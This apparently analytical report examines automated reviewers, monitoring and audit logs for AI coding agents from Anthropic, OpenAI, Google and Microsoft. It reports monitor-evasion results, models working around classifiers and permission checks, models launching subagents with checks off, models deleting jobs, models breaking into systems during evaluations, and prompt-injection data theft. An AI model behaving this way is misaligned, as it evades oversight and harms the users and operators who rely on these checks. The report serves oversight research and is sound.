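According to a footnote, recall for prompt injection fell from 99.3% to 90.2% when OpenAI included all its attack categories, among them destructive deletions and data tampering. The miss rate therefore rose about 14-fold, from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If they are right, the test set included actions labelled dangerous that its own makers didn't think worth blocking, and the recall figure partly reflects how they labelled them. The 90.2% figure is probably more relevant to someone who mainly worries about deleted files.

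OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind any of the recall figures, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval, though they can for auto mode.

### What Auto-review can't see

According to the post, people and automated tools that tried to defeat Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes but didn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a scheming model, one that hides its real aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

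Ordinary mistakes can happen inside the sandbox too, and the published miss rate doesn't include them. If half of the 20 dangerous actions in the earlier example happened inside the sandbox, Auto-review would review only the other 10 and miss about 1. By default the sandbox blocks the network and most of the file system, but an agent could still ruin the project it was working on.

OpenAI's reason for accepting the limits resembles Anthropic's. Auto-review is safer than Full Access and far less tiresome than constant prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues call it a compromise. They say it performed well enough in the safety tests for OpenAI to use it internally, but they don't mention a minimum score it had to reach.

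OpenAI says it continues to monitor the reviewer in production, tracking how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, how much delay the reviewer adds, how often users override it, and which commands come up most. These measures are good at exposing false alarms because they record when users override the reviewer. A wrongly approved action looks like any other approval unless someone notices the harm, so OpenAI depends on continued red-teaming to find such actions.

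### Why nobody can rank the two reviewers

It is tempting to set OpenAI's 9.7% beside Anthropic's 17% and conclude that Auto-review is better at catching overeager agents.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What reaches the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some tool and website approvals |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases, number unpublished |
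| Attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in selected categories, 9.8% in all |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real actions | Unpublished (it denied about 1% of the requests in the snapshot) |

The two sets of overeager actions are too different for that. Anthropic took its cases from real sessions, where permission is often ambiguous, and most of the misses it examined came from that ambiguity. A synthetic case may be clearer, because its author had a particular violation in mind, or harder, if the author wanted to trick the reviewer. Readers can't tell which set is harder without seeing both.

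The reviewers also review different sets of actions. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode judges many routine commands that Codex would run in its sandbox without review. Codex's Auto-review judges the smaller group of requests that the sandbox has stopped, so the same miss rate will let through different numbers of actions in the two products. A fair comparison would include the damage an agent can do without review, such as through edits inside the project in Claude Code and anything inside the sandbox in Codex.

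The MonitoringBench figure also counts a transcript as caught if the reviewer rejects anything in it. If a transcript contained five dangerous actions and a reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would reject at least one of them 97% of the time. That reviewer could score higher than 96.1% while missing half of all dangerous actions. Auto-review is surely better than that on most cases, but this figure isn't enough to show it. One catch per transcript may be enough for a monitor that alerts a person, but a reviewer that is supposed to block each harmful action needs to do better.

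To rank the two, someone would have to run both complete products on the same tasks and have independent people label which actions were dangerous.

### Which agents Anthropic monitors, and when

Auto mode and Auto-review judge an action before it happens. Companies also monitor their own agents offline, using models to review transcripts afterwards. People then examine what the models flag, as *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. Anthropic's risk reports contain unusually detailed figures on how much of its staff's agent use it monitors this way.

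Anthropic (2026) published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, explaining that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its capability thresholds. At that time, a model monitored at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands in Claude Code for more than 90% of employees. A fairly small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection. The monitor raised around 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed the common false alarms, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts.

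According to the same report, employees' review of shell commands before they run appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every review finds nothing malicious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. This supports the case for auto mode because it suggests that careful human approval was uncommon even at a company that studies these risks.

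By April, when Anthropic published its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring was wider and more complicated. One monitor read the model's output, including its reasoning, for most internal users. It covered all output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output with signs of tool use. A more thorough monitor also read the prompts. It sampled 25% of the exchanges in which common agent programs took actions, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything.

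The 25% sampling rate for common agent programs misses little in long sessions. Suppose an agent does something dangerous and then takes ten more steps. Each later prompt normally contains the conversation so far, so the monitor could find the action in any of 11 exchanges. If it samples each exchange independently, it has about a 96% chance of reading at least one of them at 25%, compared with about 2% at the 0.2% rate for other programs. At that lower rate, an action has to be part of a long pattern before the thorough monitor is likely to see it.

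Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring system missed some agent use altogether and that there were simple ways to disable it, but redacted the details. It accepted these gaps because Mythos Preview didn't name them when researchers asked it to guess the system's main weaknesses. The company reasoned that a model can't deliberately exploit a gap it hasn't identified, so the gap only lowers the share of bad actions that the monitor catches. It acknowledged that this approach relies significantly on secrecy. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found several new weaknesses. The best attack strategy evaded the monitors almost every time.

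All of this monitoring happens after the action, and Anthropic writes that it is unsuitable for irreversible actions. For the most autonomous internal uses, the company therefore also used either a sandbox or auto mode's reviewer. It had not tested either against the catastrophic risks in the report. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards, because the model had already got past earlier versions to do harmless things. Ordinary Claude Code users were unlikely to see this warning, which appeared in a long risk report on a model with limited release.

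This system mostly doesn't cover customers' agents. The April report lists thumbs-down ratings in the app, emails and social media posts as sources of information about strange behaviour in outside use.

### One component or the whole system

This report also describes another monitor, which watches models during training for reward hacks, tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In Anthropic's test, the monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the hacks repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, it brought about 40% of them below that threshold. Anthropic's 10 April correction to the report limited these results to one key component.

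Another result in the same report shows why this distinction matters. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The offline monitor flagged the relevant exchanges each time, so both would have counted as successes in a test of the monitor alone, but neither case reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the later filtering stage probably dropped them because it concentrated on catastrophic risks, although the company would have liked to see them.

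That later stage discarded 95% of the flags from the thorough monitor. Anthropic tested it by hiding five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the stage forwarded four of them. Anthropic hadn't tested the corresponding stage for the other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems they discarded. It also hadn't run adversarial tests on the complete path from an agent's action to a person's screen. The high detection rates in the report, such as 100% on one set of synthetic dangerous transcripts, measure what the monitor flags, so the share that a person sees could be much lower.

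### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic published its next company-wide risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The sampling rates for monitoring had not changed since April, judging by the list in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is.

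The review also describes an incident from the report that involved nearly every gap. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and the offline monitors didn't cover it. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

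Anthropic knew that its monitoring didn't reach everyone, because it had disclosed this in general terms, but nobody seems to have reviewed the old instructions after the risks changed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping their checks. Offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

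Evaluations were another known gap. The April report stated that offline monitoring covered neither reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) nor most evaluations, though Anthropic kept logs of most of them for later investigation. In July, a transcript review found that Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, as early as April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed an escape from one of its own test environments, as Anthropic explained on 31 August.

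The logs did make the later investigation possible. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, fairly objects to the August report's reliance on monitoring. Anthropic argues in part that it would notice if its models behaved badly on a large scale, yet it had not noticed real break-ins until it went looking for them. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This addressed a gap it had described in April, and came after an incident at a competitor.

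In its later assessment of these break-ins, Anthropic mentioned auto mode's reviewer among the safeguards that would add a layer of defence in ordinary use. In April, it had judged that a strong model could probably get past the reviewer or the sandbox. The two statements are compatible, since even an unreliable layer stops some actions. But how reassuring the first one is depends on how often the reviewer misses actions by a model that is trying to get around it, and the launch evaluation of 52 overeager actions wasn't designed to measure that.

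Anthropic's recent system cards give some evidence of how often models try to get around safeguards. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. For the later Mythos 5.1, it reports rare cases of the model working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled, much as in the August incident. Together, these Mythos 5.1 cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses).

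A rate that low is encouraging, but a million completions could still include up to about 100 such attempts, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. The percentage also includes only what the monitors caught in the traffic they read, so it would not have included the subagent that deleted the cluster jobs.

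## Limits stated in product documentation and bug-bounty rules

Anthropic's internal monitoring mostly doesn't cover customers' agents, so a business that wants to know what its employees' agents have done needs its own records. Some products don't keep the records a customer would expect. When makers disclose limits like these, they often do so on a help page for administrators or in the rules of a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws.

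### Claude Cowork and its missing records

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. The user gives it a folder and describes a result, such as an expense report made from photographs of receipts. The agent then reads, writes and deletes files in the folder until it has finished.

A company that buys Claude for its staff has three main ways to review how they used it. The audit log lists events such as sign-ins and deleted conversations, and data exports contain the text of chats, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*. The Compliance API lets security software collect chats and activity records automatically.

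According to Anthropic's help page for administrators, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), none of the three covered Cowork during its research preview in early 2026. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Cowork was on by default, so administrators had to turn it off to follow this advice. An administrator who hadn't read the page might leave it on, and the whole staff could then use Cowork with no audit trail.

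Customers also couldn't easily follow the advice for only part of their staff, because one switch controlled Cowork for the whole organisation. A hospital that wanted Cowork in its marketing department but not in departments that handle patient records had to ask its contact at Anthropic or the sales team.

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) for developers' tools.

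| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 January | Anthropic opens the research preview to subscribers on its Max plan, on Macs only |
| 16 January | Pro subscribers get access |
| 27 March | The help page for organisations still lists all three exclusions |
| 9 April | Anthropic drops the preview label and makes Cowork generally available |
| 7 July | Cowork starts to reach web and mobile, with sessions running on Anthropic's servers |
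| 3 August | The Compliance API covers sessions started on web or mobile, in beta |
| 11 August | Beta coverage extends to sessions on users' own computers |
| 26 August | Coverage of Cowork sessions leaves beta |

Anthropic therefore removed the preview label from Cowork on the desktop about four months before the Compliance API covered that version. An archived copy of the help page from 13 days before the general release includes the warning, but it is unclear whether the warning was still there on release day.

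Anthropic's launch announcement, *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, does not warn that the Compliance API's records leave out Cowork sessions. It mentions the records only to explain that customers can match them with another kind of log, so an administrator could easily have assumed that they included Cowork sessions.

The April release made the earlier advice easier to follow. Enterprise customers could now turn Cowork on for some teams and not others. Anthropic also expanded Cowork's support for OpenTelemetry, a standard format for sending records of software activity to a customer's own monitoring system. These records now included the files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule had approved each action. A company with a capable security team could then watch Cowork quite closely. But it had to set up and store the records itself, and Anthropic had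 warned that OpenTelemetry didn't replace audit logging.

### How Syracuse University read the warning

Syracuse University had turned Cowork off for all its users by February 2026, according to its campus page *Claude Cowork*. The university quotes Anthropic's warning and calls the missing audit trail "the most critical concern". Without an audit trail, staff would have no central view of which files Cowork had opened or what it had done to them.

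Anthropic had warned only about regulated work, but Syracuse applied the warning to all work. The university reasoned that someone might give Cowork a folder that happened to contain student records or passwords, and it would never find out. That seems sensible for any organisation that keeps regulated files on the same laptops as other files.

Syracuse University also cited the preview label as a reason to wait. But a customer that relied mainly on the label might have turned Cowork on in April, when the records Syracuse was concerned about were still missing.

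A warning about one product can also create false confidence in another. Syracuse recommended Claude Code as an alternative because it was "covered by enterprise audit infrastructure". But Anthropic didn't add Claude Code session transcripts to the Compliance API until August, in the same update that added Cowork's. Syracuse may have had other records in mind, but an investigator who searched the Compliance API that spring wouldn't have found a transcript of what Claude Code had done on someone's laptop.

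### What the August update left out

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the update as closing a gap for security and compliance teams. It doesn't explain why Cowork shipped without these records or why Anthropic later added them. Refusals like Syracuse's would have given the company a commercial reason to add them.

The transcripts contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the agent's tool calls with their text results. They omit the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and images and PDFs, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic assembles the transcript from requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the computer. It warns that the transcript records what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the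 device".

Suppose an employee asks Cowork to tidy a folder of invoices, and the agent runs a script that moves 300 files and accidentally overwrites 12. An investigator can read the script and its output. If the script printed only "done", the names of the 12 lost files may not be in the transcript. The company would need separate security software on the laptop to identify those files.

Some customers don't get transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the Compliance API covers Cowork only for Enterprise customers, and only after an organisation's Primary Owner switches it on. It leaves out sessions that ended before then, as well as local sessions under a zero-retention arrangement, in which Anthropic keeps no copy of the content. Businesses on the smaller Team plan have Cowork on by default but can't get transcripts through the API, though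 they can use OpenTelemetry.

Claude's audit log probably still doesn't cover Cowork. Harmonic Security's guide *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), updated on 14 September, reports that the exported log contains no Cowork events. Harmonic sells security tools for Claude, so it has an interest in reporting gaps, but it also corrected its earlier advice once the Compliance API began covering Cowork. Anthropic's list of audit log events has no Cowork entries either, but this is weak evidence on its own because the newest entries date from July 2025, before Cowork existed.

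By 27 November, Anthropic had removed the advice about regulated workloads from its help page. Anthropic now states there that the Compliance API captures Cowork sessions, that administrators can't centrally delete the history of local sessions, and that OpenTelemetry still doesn't replace audit logging. It doesn't state there whether the audit log or data exports now include Cowork, so it has clearly announced the end of only one of the three gaps it named in March.

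Cowork is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic previously told these organisations not to use Cowork, but its contract for handling patient data now covers Cowork sessions in the desktop app once an Enterprise customer on the HIPAA-ready plan applies a further configuration.

A similar delay has happened since, on a smaller scale. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, became generally available on 26 August, according to Harmonic Security. Anthropic added the agent's transcripts to the Compliance API, in beta, on 18 September.

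### Records that Copilot Studio was supposed to keep

A customer can plan around a missing log if the maker admits that it's missing. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, customers had the opposite problem, because Microsoft had documented log entries that the product didn't create. (Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product, had an audit log flaw of its own.)

Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found the discrepancy in August 2025. They created a test agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the entries to reach Microsoft's audit log. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), four kinds of change left no entry: publishing an agent, sharing it, changing how its users sign in, and changing its conversation logging. Without these entries, an investigator may be unable to tell who exposed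 an agent to outsiders or stopped it from logging conversations.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated its severity "Important", and fixed it by 5 October. But in November, Datadog found that two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft promised another fix by 15 January. The next day, Datadog confirmed that one of the events was now appearing some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, and Datadog published its account eight days later.

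Microsoft confirmed the original gap. The only evidence that it returned comes from Datadog's tests, and an intermittent fault might depend on something particular to Datadog's account. Microsoft had agreed in September that its customers' logs were incomplete, but Datadog Security Labs' timeline lists no notice to those customers before the article appeared. Microsoft may have issued one elsewhere. An administrator who checked the documentation during those months would have had good reason to think the log was complete.

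### Who decides what counts as a defect

Datadog had also reported a fifth event as missing. In November Microsoft ruled that the logging for this event worked as intended, and updated its documentation to match. For the other four events, it changed the product to match the documentation.

Both responses removed a mismatch between the product and its documentation, but only the fix to the product gave investigators new information. Microsoft may well have been right about the fifth event, since documentation can be wrong. But customers had no say in whether Microsoft corrected the product or the documentation. A product's maker largely decides which weaknesses count as defects, because a weakness counts as one when the product does less than the maker said it would.

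If a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, it normally rates the severity, assigns someone to fix the flaw and, if it runs a bug bounty, pays the researcher. The flaw may also get a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that security teams use to find software that needs updating. None of this usually happens if the vendor rules that the behaviour is intended or that the problem lies outside its threat model, the set of attacks and circumstances it designed the product to withstand.

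Vendors need to be able to make these rulings, because researchers report a lot of harmless behaviour and a company can't promise to protect a product against everything. But a vendor also saves money and avoids embarrassment when it declines to call something a flaw. An outsider who disagrees can usually do little except publish the finding.

A vendor can also classify a reported problem as already known, which means it accepts that the problem exists but doesn't pay for further reports of it. This makes sense for a single bug that 50 people might find in a week, but Google has applied the rule to whole classes of failure.

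### Google's known issues in Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI agents, in November 2025. By default, the AI model decided whether a command was safe to run without the user's approval, according to *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Antigravity also had no approval prompts for tools that users connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other services.

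On 20 November, days after Antigravity's launch, Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) reported that the product's terms of use included the sentence "Antigravity is known to have certain security limitations". The terms named data theft and unauthorised code execution among the risks, and outside researchers were already sending Google reports of both. According to Rehberger, Google began publicly documenting the specific problems only after those reports arrived.

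By 25 November, Google's Bug Hunters site, which handles reports from outsiders, had a public list of known issues. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes two of them, in which a prompt injection could lead an agent to leak the user's data or run an attacker's code. Google was not offering rewards for reports of either kind of failure while it worked on fixes.

A few days earlier, according to a researcher whom Willison quotes, Google had responded to a report about leaked data by calling the behaviour intended. If that account is accurate, Google went from calling at least some leaks intended to working on a fix within about a week. The researchers' publicity probably helped, but Google may also have made its first ruling too quickly.

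Antigravity's terms of use are good evidence that someone at Google knew about the general risks at launch. Rehberger says he had reported some of the specific flaws in May to Windsurf, the maker of an earlier coding tool. Google later paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to Windsurf's code and built Antigravity on it. This doesn't prove that the person who approved the launch had seen those reports and accepted the risk. Rehberger guesses that Google's security team "was caught a bit off guard" by the release, which would mean that the company shipped a known issue without properly accepting the risk.

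In *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, ndevtk (2026) quotes the list in March as also inviting a report if the problem occurs when automatic command execution is off. It isn't clear whether Google added this later or included it from the start, but either way Google was apparently treating that setting as a boundary it intended to defend.

Google's response to another report fits this interpretation. On 6 January 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported a way to run code despite Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. An attacker who runs code on someone's computer can do the same harm in either mode, but Google treated this as a known issue when the user had left the agent to decide and as a vulnerability that earned a reward when the user had chosen the strict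 setting. That policy is coherent, but it means Google promises less to everyone who keeps the default settings.

It is hard to say how long the known issues should take to fix. Rehberger describes them as relatively simple bugs, mainly because Google could require approval for risky tools by default. AppSec Santa, a newsletter on software security, reported in July 2026 that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argue that a model update can't fix attacks of this general kind, because models can't reliably separate the code they are reading from instructions they should follow. The two views are compatible, since Google can add approval prompts and close particular attack routes fairly quickly, while the class of failure may remain on the list for years.

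Leaving a whole class unrewarded for that long gives researchers less reason to look for new examples, some of which may be worse than those Google knows about or may need a different fix. Google could reduce this problem by paying for reports that reveal a new cause or show how to bypass an existing fix. Its invitation to report failures when automatic execution is off partly addresses the problem.

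Ordinary users were more likely to see other notices. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that Google warns users when they first set up Antigravity. A dialog also asks whether they trust a project and warns that its files may lead an agent to take unsafe actions. Mindgard, an AI security company, objects that users must agree to trust a project before they can use any of the main features. Someone who declines in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can still do most of their work, while in Antigravity the only real alternative is to use another product.

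### Approval and the threat model

According to AppSec Santa, the makers of six coding assistants responded differently to the same security report in July 2026. Some fixed the weakness, others had not fixed it when the report appeared, and Anthropic called it outside its threat model. The disagreement was partly about what a user accepts by approving something.

Anthropic argued that the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit, so the result was the user's decision. This argument has considerable merit, because an agent needs the power to change files, and any tool with that power can do damage if its user approves the wrong change. If makers were held responsible for every bad approval, they would probably add more prompts and make approval fatigue worse. AppSec Santa, which is critical of the industry, considers Anthropic's position defensible.

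The reply is that people can only approve what they are shown. If the prompt leaves out the fact that makes an edit dangerous, the user has approved a different edit from the one the agent makes. A more careful user would do no better, because the prompt doesn't include the necessary information. The earlier decision to trust the folder doesn't help much either, since programmers routinely open other people's projects to find out what is in them.

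The reply seems stronger, at least where a prompt appeared but was incomplete. The maker chooses what the prompt displays, and users cannot easily check it. Anthropic's argument works better when the prompt states the danger plainly and the user clicks through anyway.

Anthropic had already added a relevant warning to Claude Code in February, and current versions make a further check before writing the file. Anthropic evidently thought the behaviour was worth improving, even though it wouldn't call it a vulnerability. So the ruling may have made little difference to people with an up-to-date version.

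AppSec Santa gives CVE numbers for the flaws in Amazon's and Cursor's products but none for Claude Code, so a security team that uses CVE entries to decide which programs to update might leave an older version of Claude Code in place. The newsletter suggests that buyers ask vendors whether they document the reports they decline, and whether customers can see that documentation before signing a contract.

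### Who sees the notice and who bears the risk

These cases differ most in who is likely to learn about the weakness.

| | Who is likely to see a notice | Owner or date for a fix | Who bears the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cowork's missing records | Administrators who read the help page | None in the March warning | The customer, and people whose data the agent handles |
| Antigravity's known issues | Researchers who read the bounty rules | Google's team, with no date reported | The programmer and their employer |
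| Antigravity's trust dialog | Everyone who opens a project | None | The programmer and their employer |
| Claude Code and the threat model | Mostly readers of the security report | None under the ruling, though Anthropic changed the product | The user who approved the edit |
| Copilot Studio's missing events | Nobody, until Datadog published | Microsoft's engineers, with a January target given to Datadog | The customer |

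Google put its more specific warnings about Antigravity in bug-bounty rules that few programmers have any reason to read. Every user sees the trust dialog, but it is so general that it is hard to act on. Google could have linked the dialog to the list in the bounty rules and used the dialog to tell users which setting it was prepared to defend.

Anthropic's help page was better in this respect. It was specific, addressed people who could switch Cowork off, and advised them when to do so, but nobody had to read it. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by leaving Cowork off in each organisation until an administrator had seen the warning, much as Claude Code makes users accept responsibility before it skips permission checks.

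None of the notices gives the name of a person who accepted the risk or a date for reconsidering it. Under the US military's safety procedure, someone of suitable rank would have had to sign off on the risk before anyone was exposed to it. A software company has good reasons not to publish an employee's name, but it could state which team is responsible for the problem and when it will next review it. The only specific deadline in these cases was the mid-January one Microsoft promised Datadog, and customers learned of it in March, after it had passed.

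The people with the most to lose often can't see any notice or act on it. If Cowork had exposed a student's records at Syracuse, the student would have had no part in the decision to use it and, without an audit trail, might never have found out. Students were protected because an administrator read a help page. On the Team plan, where Cowork is on by default and the Compliance API isn't available, that protection still depends on an administrator reading the documentation.

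## Experiments and usage data on approval prompts and automated reviewers

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 knowing that its automated reviewer missed 17% of a small set of overeager actions. University researchers later tested the same reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on several plans and published the tests behind the change, so outsiders can see how it revisited the weakness it had accepted in March.

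### How people answer approval prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The group of users still seeing prompts may have changed between those months, since some had switched to auto mode.

A careful person can also have a high approval rate. If one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command, someone who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes will still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic contrasts the prompts with the plans Claude can present for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with.

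In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

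OpenAI had found the same habit among its own staff, many of whom had allowed every command beginning with "python". Trębacz and colleagues add that one configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with the checks off. AI company employees presumably know what such a rule does, so better warnings alone probably wouldn't stop them from adding one.

Because of these rules, the 97% covers only the commands that still produce a prompt. Someone who has allowed all Python programs, for example, is never asked to approve a dangerous one. In practice, manual approval therefore leaves many commands unchecked.

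Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in a different kind of approval, the review of code changes that agents submit to a project. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's changes and 3.8 points for those of another agent, Devin, but barely changed for Codex and Cursor. The agents may also have improved over the period, and the study had too little data to separate the effect of any improvement from that of habit.

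*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 105 of them partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even a rested and attentive user could have approved it.

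Some people who approve everything may still be watching their agents, which an approval rate doesn't measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an Anthropic measurement suggesting that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then tested auto mode's reviewer on the same commands.

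The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
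| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having both a person and the automated reviewer check every command would have caught 943 commands (89.6%) in this study, hardly more than the reviewer caught alone. It would also have brought back all the approval prompts.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the testers' approvals, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving, or failed to recognise the danger.

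*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect of reviewer fatigue. In its model, a system that sends a person 500 actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five, because the person stops examining them. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, but the decline among Anthropic's testers supports the model's main assumption that reviewers tire.

The reviewer's 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll software company Gusto included a denial. But that figure doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

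Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor repeated the same 20, for example, the automated reviewer's 89% would be much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests, because the reviewer faced only 20 distinct problems. The human figure is more reliable because every answer came from a different person. Its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%.

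### Would developers do better on their own systems?

The testers worked in a disposable environment, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command, and doing so could even be sensible. A developer who approves the wrong deletion, however, may spend the weekend restoring a customer's data. Developers also know which database is live and who owns each branch, which someone new to a project can't easily tell.

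The testers' background also isn't entirely clear. The article's text calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them "paid developers", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The difference matters because people who don't often use a command line would be more likely to miss a dangerous command.

Other differences probably made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, while a developer at the end of a working day may be less attentive. Many developers have also been clicking "approve" for months and have rules that keep the riskiest commands from producing a prompt.

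How often people block an agent's overreach depends heavily on the conditions. In an independent experiment (Yan 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study.

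Yan's participants had an easier job. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The session took only about 11 minutes. Even so, 12 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

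Clearer prompts would therefore probably help people catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, perhaps a lot more. But dangerous commands are rare in real coding sessions, as they were in Anthropic's study, and rarity makes them easy to miss. A developer would have to refuse almost nine out of ten to match the automated reviewer. Most developers who approve 97% of prompts probably don't refuse that many, though the gap between them and the reviewer may be much smaller on their own systems than the study's 75 percentage points.

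The study offers almost no evidence about how well careful developers catch dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one, so Anthropic can't tell a careful tester from one who happened to be paying attention at that moment. Testing each person with several dangerous commands would have shown whether some people catch nearly all of them.

### Attacks by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

The commands in the tester study were plainly dangerous. Anthropic also had two outside companies test auto mode against deliberate attacks.

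Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

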